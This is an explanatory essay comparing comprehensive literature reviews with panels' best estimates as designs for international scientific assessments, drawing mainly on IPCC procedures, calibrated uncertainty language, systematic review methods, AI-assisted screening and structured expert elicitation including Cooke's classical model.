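# Comprehensive Literature Review or Expert Best Estimate: Two Designs for International Scientific Assessments, from Climate to Frontier AI

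## What an international scientific assessment is and the two ways to write one

An international scientific assessment is a report in which a panel mandated by several governments evaluates existing research on a problem those governments face. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces the practice from a UN committee on atomic radiation (founded in 1955) through the IPCC (1988) and a biodiversity platform (2012) to the UN's scientific panel on artificial intelligence (2025).

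A panel can write an assessment in two ways. In a comprehensive review, it aims to cover all the relevant literature and present the range of findings and views fairly. In a best estimate, it states its own judgement of the most likely answer, with a range or a probability. The two designs produce much the same report where the evidence is plentiful and consistent, but the reports differ where research is thin, divided or out of date.

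### What an assessment adds to a study or a memo

A study reports one team's new result, and readers have to work out how it fits with other research. An assessment brings together existing results without adding new ones. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) defines assessments of this kind as collective processes in which experts review, analyse and synthesise knowledge to meet the information needs of users. Those needs therefore determine which questions the experts address.

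An advisory memo also answers a user's question, but through a much simpler process. Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt (2017), in *Scientific assessments*, call this an expert report. A client orders it under contract, one author or a small self-appointed team writes it in weeks or months, close colleagues may be its only reviewers, and it often ends in explicit recommendations. Scholes and colleagues think this is fine for uncontested technical questions. For problems that are both technically complex and socially contested, they recommend a "complex assessment". A large and diverse team works on it for 18 to 36 months, after a long period of organisation, and the review often produces thousands of documented comments. The team has to make subjective judgements, and make them openly, but it does not tell governments what to do.

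An assessment's procedures are meant to earn several kinds of trust. The National Research Council separates salience (users find the information relevant), credibility (other experts accept its technical quality) and legitimacy (users and other interested parties regard the process as fair). A report can have one without the others. More than 1,500 scientists contributed to the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, and Scholes and colleagues rate its technical quality as high. But its authors had worked largely apart from the national governments they were writing for, and those governments mostly ignored it.

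### The IPCC as the standard model

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Representatives of its 195 member governments form the Panel and make the main decisions in plenary sessions. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), the governments elect a Bureau of scientists to guide the work, hundreds of volunteer experts write the reports, and the organisation does no research of its own. A chair, currently the energy researcher Jim Skea, leads the Bureau, and a small secretariat runs the process.

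The authors belong to three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation (ways to limit climate change). A separate task force writes methods for counting national emissions. Each working group produces a volume, and a synthesis report then combines their findings.

Governments nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The Panel then decides whether to go ahead and, if so, with what scope and budget. The Bureau of the relevant working group picks the authors, mainly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The second draft comes with a draft summary for policymakers, the short part that governments will later approve line by line. Each chapter's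 review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

This is a great deal of work. By the IPCC's count, 234 authors drew on some 14,000 publications for the physical science volume of the sixth assessment. That volume received 78,007 of the whole assessment's 206,478 review comments, according to the IPCC's (2024) factsheet on the review process. Authors must answer every comment on the first and second drafts in writing, and the answers become public.

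A full cycle takes five to seven years. The seventh began in July 2023, and in March the IPCC (2026) still expected to finish it with a synthesis report in 2029. On December 4, 2026 the Panel agreed its budget for 2027 but again postponed a decision on the timetable for the three main volumes, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the volumes by 2028, in time for that year's climate summit. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those asking for more time, arguing that haste would reduce rigour and shut out scientists from poorer countries.

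Governments endorse different parts of a report in different ways. The IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013) use the word "approval" only for the summary for policymakers, which delegates go through line by line with the authors present. The long chapters behind it receive "acceptance", which means that governments agree the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated its wording. The cover of a volume containing these chapters must state that the working group accepted it but that it was "not approved in detail".

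### The two designs in pure form

Suppose governments ask how likely some harmful event is to happen by 2040, and published studies put the chance anywhere between 10% and 60% (all numbers here are invented). A pure comprehensive review would report that range, explain which methods lead to the low figures and which to the high ones, and describe what each side says about the other, without giving its own estimate. A panel giving a pure best estimate would read the same studies, decide how much weight each deserves, add whatever else it knew, and answer that the chance is about 25%, and probably between 15% and 40%.

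Behind these two answers lie five choices about how to set up the panel and its report.

| Choice | Comprehensive review | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who is selected | Many authors, spanning disciplines, regions and schools of thought | A smaller group, picked for knowledge of the question and skill at judging it |
| What counts as evidence | All the relevant published literature | Anything that bears on the answer, including unpublished data, the panel's own calculations and experts' judgements |
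| How disagreement appears | As rival findings, each with its arguments | As the width of a range or the size of a probability, with dissents noted if need be |
| Who approves the text | Outside reviewers and the commissioning governments, who check it for balance and gaps | The panel members whose judgement it is |
| What kind of sentence comes out | "Studies find between 10% and 60%, and those using method M find less" | "We think 25% is most likely" |

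On most of these choices, the IPCC's rules lean towards the comprehensive review. In selecting authors, for example, the IPCC asks for teams that reflect the range of scientific views, include at least one and normally two or more people from developing countries, mix newcomers with veterans, and aim for gender balance. It does not ask for a record of accurate judgement, which a panel whose main product was a number would presumably want. An international panel can also be small. The IPCC's predecessor, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, had seven members (Skea, 2025, *Aspiring to consensus*).

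The IPCC's rules on evidence are less strict than their reputation. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed work, but the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* also allows grey literature, meaning research published outside peer-reviewed journals, such as government and industry reports. Authors must vouch for the quality of this literature themselves, and they sometimes fail. In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders publicly regretted a paragraph in a 938-page volume that gave a poorly substantiated date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC also sets a cut-off date for new papers. For the sixth assessment, a journal had to have accepted a paper roughly one to three months before the authors completed the final draft. A panel giving a best estimate doesn't need such a rule, because it only has to ask whether a piece of information would change its answer.

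The two designs differ most in how they handle disagreement. IPCC lead authors must identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support", together with the arguments for them. They must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. The requirement of significant support means that they do not have to cover every opinion. In a best estimate, the same disagreement mostly appears as a wider range. Unless the panel explains the range, a reader cannot tell whether all the experts were unsure or two confident camps contradicted each other.

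If whoever approves a best estimate can change the number, it is no longer the estimate of the people who made it. IPCC authors share control of their summary with 195 governments. The delegates usually find wording that everyone can accept, and when they can't, the report can record the disagreement. The 2007 summary on mitigation said that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne, and a footnote, which Skea reproduces, adds that Austria could not agree. The chapter *Governmental Approval* reports that social scientists who study these sessions credit them with creating a shared understanding of the science but also find that they lead to conflict and lowest-common-denominator wording.

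### Calibrated language

The IPCC has moved furthest towards the best estimate on the fifth choice, the kind of sentence. Its reports use calibrated language, which means fixed words for fixed levels of confidence or probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, and the IPCC's 2024 factsheet still refers readers to it. The note contains two scales, which are easy to confuse.

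One scale measures confidence in a finding. The authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. A line of evidence is one kind of support, such as models, observations or records of the past, and evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines agree. The authors then rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, and two teams could assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should give only the two ratings, without a confidence level.

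Confidence is not a probability. "High confidence" does not mean 80%, or any other percentage. For probabilities there is the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues regard the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer that authors give an actual range or a full probability distribution when they know enough. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", because a lack of knowledge belongs on the other scale, as limited evidence or low agreement.

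Skea quotes two sentences from the sixth assessment that show the difference. In the first, "high confidence" describes how well the evidence supports the claim that progress in aligning financial flows with the goals of the Paris Agreement remains slow. In the second, "likely" describes the chance that warming will exceed 1.5°C this century, given the emissions implied by the national pledges announced before the 2021 climate summit. Overusing such terms can make a finding less clear. Under the heading "Over-enthusiastic use of likelihood language", Skea shows a sentence from the fifth assessment about emission paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

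The guidance tells authors to choose a scale according to how much they know. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly understood, they give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know whether the quantity will rise or fall, or know its order of magnitude, they add a confidence level where they can. If they can give a range, they attach a probability to it if possible. When they know enough, they present a full probability distribution, including its tails, because an unlikely outcome may also be the most damaging. They need high or very high confidence in a finding to state a likelihood. The ratings for evidence and agreement describe the state of the research, as a comprehensive review does, while a full probability distribution describes the world and is therefore a best estimate.

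Every step up involves judgement, so Mastrandrea and colleagues ask chapter authors for a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence for each key finding. But a preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, finds that the framework is hard to apply in practice and often yields confidence statements that rest on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. According to the guidance, groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to the numbers in earlier reports. Its suggested remedies include having each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts and using formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities.

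### Real reports mix the two

No major assessment follows either design purely. Scholes and colleagues consider the IPCC's first report, in 1990, closer to an expert report than to the more elaborate assessments of later cycles. IPBES, the biodiversity platform founded in 2012, tells its authors that an assessment includes both a review and synthesis of available knowledge and an expert judgement of it. The first instruction in the 2010 guidance is for chapter teams to work out early where they may need to describe a range of views and where they may need a finding that represents a collective view, and to agree on a balanced way of doing this before any particular dispute comes up.

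Nearly all panels do some reviewing and some estimating, but they differ in which aim they put first when the two conflict. For example, a chapter team may believe that the studies at one end of the published range rely on a weak method, or it may find that no study yet covers an outcome that most of its members privately take seriously. The team then has to decide whether its main finding should follow the literature or its own judgement.

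## The case for comprehensive, balanced coverage

Defenders of the comprehensive review want the chapter team to follow the literature. They argue that anyone can check a citation, whereas governments have no good way to check a panel's private judgement. The IPCC's rules push authors towards sources that others can inspect. Blogs and personal communications do not count as evidence. Authors who cite something that is not publicly available must provide a copy, which the IPCC keeps after publication in case somebody alleges an error.

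A written method should also make the result depend less on who sits on the panel. If governments replaced half the experts on a panel, its best estimate could change a lot. With a written protocol, the new members would run the same searches and apply the same rules for including studies, so the findings should be similar. This matters for an international panel because governments nominate many of the experts and may not trust each other's nominees.

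Governments that disagree may also find it easier to accept the same text. The IPCC's governing principles (2013) require that differing scientific views "shall, as appropriate in the context, be represented" in the document concerned. A government that holds a minority view gives up less by accepting a report that includes that view than by endorsing a number it thinks is wrong. An agreed text carries a lot of authority. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, note that delegates to the UN climate negotiations don't usually call the agreed view into question. But it is hard to say how much of this authority comes from broad coverage. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a news report, attributes the IPCC's weight with governments to its hundreds of international authors and to approval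 by every member state, both of which a best estimate could also have.

Finally, comprehensive coverage shows readers where experts differ and why. The IPCC's review editors must make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies, and the IPCC revised its rules on the range of views after an independent review of its procedures. If two groups of researchers disagree because they treat one process differently, a government can fund research on that process, which it could not identify from a single number.

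### How a systematic review works

The systematic review fits these aims best. A team answers one specific question using a procedure that it sets in advance and others can repeat. The method is best established in medicine. *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change assessments* (Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a suitable climate question: to what extent do livestock programmes make the very poorest people less vulnerable to climate change? A team would proceed roughly as follows.

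1. **Question.** The team defines the population (the very poorest households), the intervention (a livestock programme), the comparison (perhaps similar households without one) and the outcome (some measure of vulnerability).
2. **Search protocol.** It writes down which databases it will search and with which terms, and preferably publishes this plan before starting, so that it can't quietly adjust the rules once it has seen the results.
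3. **Inclusion rules.** It decides which kinds of study count, applies the same criteria to every document, and lists what it left out as well as what it kept.
4. **Appraisal of each study.** It checks each study for bias, such as a missing baseline. It can exclude the worst studies, or repeat the analysis without them to see whether the answer changes.
5. **Synthesis.** It extracts the same information from every study. If the studies are similar enough, it can pool their numbers statistically, which is called a meta-analysis.
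6. **Grading of the findings.** It rates how much confidence each finding deserves, given all the studies behind it.

For the last step, medical reviewers commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers normally start a finding from randomised trials at high and one from observational studies at low. They can then lower the rating for five reasons: bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (for example, from a different population), imprecise estimates, and signs that some results went unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large. If the livestock question rested on a few badly randomised trials that contradicted each other, the rating might fall from high to low.

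GRADE still relies on judgement, because reviewers decide how flawed the randomisation must be before they lower a rating. But they record a reason for each change, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole rating. The IPCC's confidence scale serves a similar purpose but leaves less of a record of the reasoning, which is why Ford and colleagues want the IPCC to update its guidance. They also point to GRADE-CERQual, a version of GRADE for qualitative research, which suits the interviews and case studies common in work on adaptation.

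### Evidence maps and narrative reviews

Few parts of an international assessment look like this. Two other kinds of review are easy to confuse with a systematic one.

| | Systematic review | Evidence map | Narrative review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One specific question | What research exists on a topic | Whatever the chapter outline covers |
| Search | Follows a written protocol | Follows a written protocol | Relies on the authors' knowledge and reviewers' suggestions |
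| Study quality | The team appraises every study | The team often skips this step | The authors comment where they see a need |
| Result | An answer, with a confidence rating | A picture of clusters and gaps | A prose account with citations |

An evidence map on livestock would show how many studies exist on changing livestock practices as a form of adaptation and where they took place, but not whether the changes help. Such a map is most useful early, when a panel is deciding what to cover.

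Most international assessments are largely narrative reviews, although some chapters draw on systematic ones. The IPCC's procedures specify which sources authors may use and how they must handle them, but do not require a search protocol. Readers can therefore trace a claim to a study, but they usually can't find out why the authors picked that study over others. This makes the argument that the result depends little on who sits on the panel much weaker for an IPCC chapter, where different authors might well have cited different papers, than for a systematic review.

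One obstacle is scale, because a single chapter can cover dozens of questions and each would need its own review. Another is that the evidence on impacts and policy comes from disciplines with different ideas of what counts as knowledge. Ford and colleagues also admit that strict standards can put off climate researchers who want to try systematic methods. They propose that research teams outside the panel write the systematic reviews and maps, and that assessment authors mainly appraise these instead of individual studies. Such reviews are still scarce in climate research, partly because universities give little credit for them. Requiring protocols inside the IPCC would need new procedures, and in March 2026 the IPCC postponed its regular review of its principles and procedures to later sessions.

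### How much of the literature the IPCC covers

IPCC reports cite a shrinking share of the research on climate change. Ford and colleagues searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for work that mentions climate change, then counted the publications from each IPCC assessment period and how many of them the IPCC cited. The peer-reviewed literature grew by 14.7% a year from 1990 to 2023, doubling every 5.1 years. The cited share fell from 60% for the first report to around 15% for the sixth, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025), an essay that draws on Ford and colleagues' data.

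The share fell even though the reports cited far more work. Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos* (2026) counts 2,315 references in the reports of the first cycle and 82,523 in those of the sixth, including repeats where several chapters cite the same publication. The reports have grown accordingly. Two of the three main volumes of the sixth assessment run to more than 2,000 pages and the other to more than 3,000, so readers may struggle to locate a particular finding.

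The 15% figure calls for some caution because a paper can mention climate change without saying much about it, and Carbon Brief warns that keyword searches include irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. The growth rate also depends on the search. Report Earth's *The overwhelming growth of climate change science* describes another Web of Science search that found growth of just over 10% a year between 1990 and 2021, which doubles the literature about every seven years instead of every five. At either rate, no team of volunteers could keep up by reading everything.

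A low share doesn't prove that the coverage is unbalanced, since a well-chosen 15% could represent the whole literature fairly. Al Khourdajie suggests that authors may be concentrating on better work, though he still sees a significant risk that they overlook important findings or give them too little weight. Without a search protocol and a list of exclusions, outsiders can't tell whether authors rejected the other 85%, considered it redundant or never saw it. The IPCC is comprehensive in the range of topics it covers, but not in its coverage of individual studies.

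### False balance

False balance means giving views equal space when the evidence for them is unequal. A promise to represent every view would invite this, since a lobby could fund a few weak papers and then demand space in the report. The IPCC partly guards against it by requiring that a rival view have significant scientific or technical support. Quality weighting, in which better studies count for more, is a stronger safeguard.

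Appraisal can show that a large literature contains little evidence. Ford and colleagues give two examples from ecology. A review of how roads affect ecosystems in sub-Saharan Africa found mostly simulation results that were not based on field data. A review of investments in water-related ecosystems found that most of the "results" in the literature were proposals. Giving each paper equal weight would have overstated the evidence in both cases.

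A panel can also label its statements by how strongly the evidence supports them. In an Oxford Martin Restatement, a format for contested policy questions, authors with different scientific viewpoints debate a draft until they agree on it. They then label each statement, for example as uncontentious or strongly supported.

Imbalance can arise even without fringe views, because some teams publish more than others. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC collected emissions scenarios from modelling teams and reported statistics across them. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (2025), an analysis from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, found that the model with the most scenarios considerably influenced several key findings, including how far emissions fall by 2030. Weighting the scenarios could correct for this, but choosing the weights brings back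 some of the judgement that comprehensive review was meant to limit. The best response is to fix the weights in advance and publish them, so that critics can rerun the analysis with different ones. This makes the judgement easier to challenge, though the results still depend on it.

### Publication bias and delay

Covering all published research still gives a skewed picture if that research is skewed. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, so reviews tend to overstate effects. Language and national wealth also affect which research gets covered. More than 97% of the publications in Carbon Brief's database, which starts from the IPCC's reference lists, are in English, and scientists in poorer countries may publish too late to be included.

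Reviewers can reduce this bias by searching grey literature, as the international AI reports do, and by checking whether small studies with null results seem to be missing. They can also lower their confidence in a finding if they suspect a gap. For knowledge that people hold but haven't published, Ford and colleagues recommend structured dialogues, and describe how the biodiversity platform IPBES and a UN environmental assessment used them with Indigenous peoples. The organisers published participant-approved records of the meetings, which the assessments could then cite. None of this helps when nobody has done the research, a problem that later affected projections of ice-sheet loss.

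Delay is harder to fix. A finding published after the cut-off date for new papers has to wait for the next IPCC assessment, because the procedure for correcting errors explicitly excludes new research. At the growth rate Ford and colleagues found, about half the literature will be newer than the last report by the time the next one appears.

The usual answer is a living review, which a team updates as new studies come out. Ford and colleagues describe a version for evidence maps, which researchers used during the COVID pandemic. The team trains a machine learning model to recognise and categorise relevant articles, and the model then adds new ones to the map as they appear, though it misclassifies some. When speed matters more than completeness, a team can do a rapid review, simplifying some steps of a systematic review and reporting how this affects the risk of bias.

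Living methods would help IPCC authors, who could start each cycle with a current map of the research instead of starting from scratch. These methods would help less with the official findings, which governments must approve. Governments have failed for about three years to agree on publication dates for a single set of reports, so they seem unlikely to approve a text that changes every month.

### AI-assisted screening

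AI tools could improve coverage and reduce delay. Their best-tested use is screening, in which reviewers sort search results into relevant and irrelevant papers. Experts label a sample by hand, and a model trained on those labels predicts which of the remaining papers are relevant. In active learning, reviewers first check the papers the model rates most likely to be relevant, and the model learns from the new labels. Al Khourdajie cites a team that used machine learning to map 100,000 studies of climate impacts. Other tools search by meaning instead of keywords, which helps when disciplines use different words for the same thing.

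In 2025, Ford and colleagues and Al Khourdajie judged that AI tools were still largely incapable of critical appraisal. The largest analyses used only titles and abstracts, and a model trained on a mostly English literature could reproduce that literature's gaps. AI models have improved greatly since then, so some of these limits may no longer apply. Buck and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can cut the time needed for a systematic review from months to hours. They also cite a warning that this could flood the scientific record with poor reviews, which assessment authors would have to sort through.

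Al Khourdajie sees two roles for the IPCC. It could produce its own maps and screened lists with validated tools, or it could assess AI-generated reviews that other researchers have published, as it would any other paper. The second role fits its existing mandate more closely, but its authors would have to know the tools well enough to spot their weaknesses. Either way, he would leave appraisal, synthesis and confidence ratings to experts.

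Whether governments and the public would accept the result is a separate issue. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, imagine futures that differ in how much of the work people automate and how far society trusts AI:

- **Rise of the agents** (high automation, high trust): AI agents screen new papers continuously, and authors mostly verify their work.
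- **Superior truth machine** (low automation, high trust): outsiders use AI to look for omissions and to write "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same literature.
- **Anticipatory resistance** (low automation, low trust): authors sort through the growing literature by hand, while some people see the limits on AI as a way for rich countries to keep control.
- **Public backlash** (high automation, low trust): some chapter teams refuse to use the tools, and any use of AI damages the report's reputation.

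These thought experiments bring out a tension in the case for comprehensive coverage, because its defenders want both complete coverage and a text that governments accept. Buck and colleagues argue that AI might be excellent at synthesising the literature and still undermine the political consensus, which depends partly on hundreds of researchers and delegates having worked through the evidence together. Using AI to screen papers seems the safest place to start, because people still read and argue about the papers it selects. Any IPCC policy on AI needs the consent of member governments. According to Down To Earth, they agreed at their October 2026 session on a process for using AI appropriately in IPCC work.

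### A range that answers no question

Even a complete, up-to-date and well-weighted review may leave governments without an answer to their question. A minister who reads the range of 10% to 60% in the earlier invented example learns what researchers have found, but not what to expect. The range isn't a probability statement either, because its ends depend on which studies exist. One new outlier would widen it, even if the year's other findings had made researchers more certain.

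Reviewers sometimes produce a single answer through meta-analysis, which gives a pooled estimate with a margin of error. But pooling needs fairly similar studies, and these are often lacking for the questions that governments send to international panels. Where pooling isn't possible, defenders of the comprehensive review say that explaining why the estimates differ is more useful than giving one number. If all the low figures come from one method, a minister can ask whether that method suits the case. Different readers may also need different parts of the range, since someone planning for emergencies will care most about the upper end. Ford and colleagues similarly argue that a review that is relevant to policy without prescribing it compares policy options on several criteria and leaves the choice to the reader.

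This reply works well when studies differ over something the reader can decide, such as how fast a country will cut its emissions. It is much weaker when they differ over a fact about the world, because the minister still has to act on some number and will usually be less able to choose it well than the people who read the studies.

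## The case for a panel's best estimate

Advocates of a best estimate argue that somebody always weighs the evidence before a government acts, even if nobody writes the result down. If a panel gives only a range, such as 10% to 60%, that job passes to officials, lobbyists and journalists, who have less time than the panel to read the studies. Lobbyists can also quote whichever end of the range suits them and truthfully cite the panel.

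Experts also know things that a literature search won't find. M. Granger Morgan, who works on engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, has run elicitations on topics from climate to the cost of nuclear reactors. In a talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he describes bringing along a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature. When an expert's answer conflicts with a research group's work, the colleague points this out. Sometimes the expert had forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows it well but discounts it, perhaps because of grave doubts about how the group calibrates its instruments. A review could account for such doubts only if somebody had published them.

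Time is another reason to ask a panel for its best estimate. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, calls experts' probability judgements a valuable addition to other evidence. He thinks they can help when a decision has to be made before the research can be done, though he does not see them as a cheap alternative to research. Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, go further and call formal elicitation one of the only ways to synthesise knowledge when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

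Morgan limits the case to topics that somebody can actually predict. People can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for forecasting it. He becomes more doubtful as questions move away from natural science and well-tested models towards individual and social behaviour.

Asking experts for estimates can also reveal disagreement, which defenders of the comprehensive review claim as a strength of their own design. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents report. An elicitation keeps a lone dissenter's answer on the record, even if that person might have lost the argument over wording in a negotiated text.

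### How a structured elicitation works

The organisers first define the quantity so precisely that someone could in principle measure it. "How dangerous is this chemical?" is too vague, because two experts could agree on every fact and still give different answers. Morgan's teaching example is the time a colleague would need to drive to the airport if he left right now, in normal traffic, with no major accident or ice storm. Without those conditions, two people's estimates might differ simply because only one of them allowed for an ice storm.

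Next they choose the experts. Morgan includes someone from every major school of thought, because he wants to learn the range of responsible judgement in the field rather than draw a representative sample, as a pollster would. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people more for their knowledge of the subject than for their training in statistics, which makes the next step, training the experts, more important.

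In training, the experts learn to express uncertainty as probabilities and to watch for mental shortcuts such as availability (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind) and anchoring (starting from one number and adjusting too little). The organisers also review the available evidence with the experts, so that nobody answers without knowing about a relevant paper.

Some protocols then include test questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. In an elicitation on food-borne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the organisers told 48 experts that inspectors had taken 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016 and asked them to estimate how many had tested positive for *Salmonella* (the answer was 200).

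For each question, the experts usually state three quantiles. They think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the 5% quantile, an equal chance of falling above or below the 50% quantile (the median), and a 5% chance of exceeding the 95% quantile. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because an expert who starts with the best estimate tends to anchor on it and give too narrow a range. His colleague first gives 45 minutes as the longest possible drive. Asked whether it ever took longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight, and raises the maximum to 65.

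The organisers may then combine the answers, but averaging quantiles can mislead. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes in. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a range of roughly 0 to 11, which better reflects how much the two disagree.

Finally, the panel records every member's reasons, so a critic can challenge a particular assumption, much as they could challenge a recorded step in a GRADE rating. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) requires this record even in the simpler versions of elicitation, which it offers because the full procedure is slow and expensive.

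Protocols differ in many details, and *Reference Case Methods* found that the recommendations on almost every choice of method lack empirical support. The main exception is how to combine the experts' answers, on which researchers have collected a lot of data.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-tested way of combining experts' judgments. It weights each expert by two scores from the test questions. The calibration score measures whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are.

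An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, writes out the scoring, which in slightly simplified notation is:

- Calibration: C = 1 − F(2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ))
- Information: I = the average over all test questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)
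- Weight: w is proportional to C × I if C is at least α, and is otherwise zero

N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the share of true values that should fall in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. The sum in the first line grows as these shares diverge. F is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. C is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. In the second line, rₖ is the fraction of the question's whole plausible range that bin k takes up, so tight bins give a high score. The cut-off α removes poorly calibrated experts, and the analyst chooses the value that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions.

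As an example, two invented experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's four bins contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 true values, which is close to the ideal, and C is 0.68. The second expert's bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have missed only one, and C is 0.0018. Even if narrower ranges gave the second expert twice the information score, the first would get about 190 times the weight. Most cut-offs would exclude the second expert altogether.

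### Does weighting by performance work?

Performance weights did better than equal weights in the early tests, but the tests favored them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and a colleague judged the combined estimates by the same formula that had set the weights, and on the same questions.

The best test of experts' estimates would be the real answers, but these seldom become available, so researchers use cross-validation on test questions instead. With ten test questions, the analyst weights the experts by their performance on eight, scores the combined estimate on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of leaving out two. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26. If the two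 were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 0.001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42.

Earlier work by other researchers was less favourable to performance weights. In one check they did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another check found no significant difference across 40 studies. Both checks left out one question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the relative weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the combined estimate is then tested on that question. Their argument is sound, though Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome.

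The advantage of performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. Cooke and colleagues report that equal weighting was slightly better calibrated on questions not used to set the weights, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weighting. But in Colson and Cooke's data, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative, and doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. Which method scores better overall therefore depends on how much narrowness counts, and Cooke's own formula determines that. Performance weighting also did better on a simpler measure, as its median was closer to the true value in 74% of the predictions in an earlier cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues.

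Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others or were only lucky. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore persistently better at judging uncertainty, but most are not good at it. Based on their answers to the test questions, about three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail a standard calibration test. A panel chosen by reputation will probably include many experts who would fail.

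Even a panel that won't score its experts gains from asking them for full ranges. The usual shortcut is to average their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that this typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. On the ground beef question, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200.

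More recently, Calleo has objected that the formula treats test questions as independent, when organisers often ask about the same indicator in several countries or years. If one shock moves them all, a well-calibrated expert misses several questions at once and looks incompetent. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Across 45 published studies, allowing for moderate dependence would move more than 5% of the weight between experts in 29% to 44% of cases, so weights from the current formula are not reliable to the second decimal place. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing more varied questions, and Calleo proposes corrected scores.

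### Delphi and informal consensus

Most expert panels don't use test questions. In the Delphi method, one of the first formal ways to elicit judgements, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends round a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds. Because of the anonymity, a junior researcher can disagree with a Nobel laureate without knowing it. But agreement at the end doesn't show that the answer is right, since the experts may just have moved towards the middle. According to *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, keeping experts anonymous and apart makes their judgements more independent, but organisers then cannot check that everyone understood the questions.

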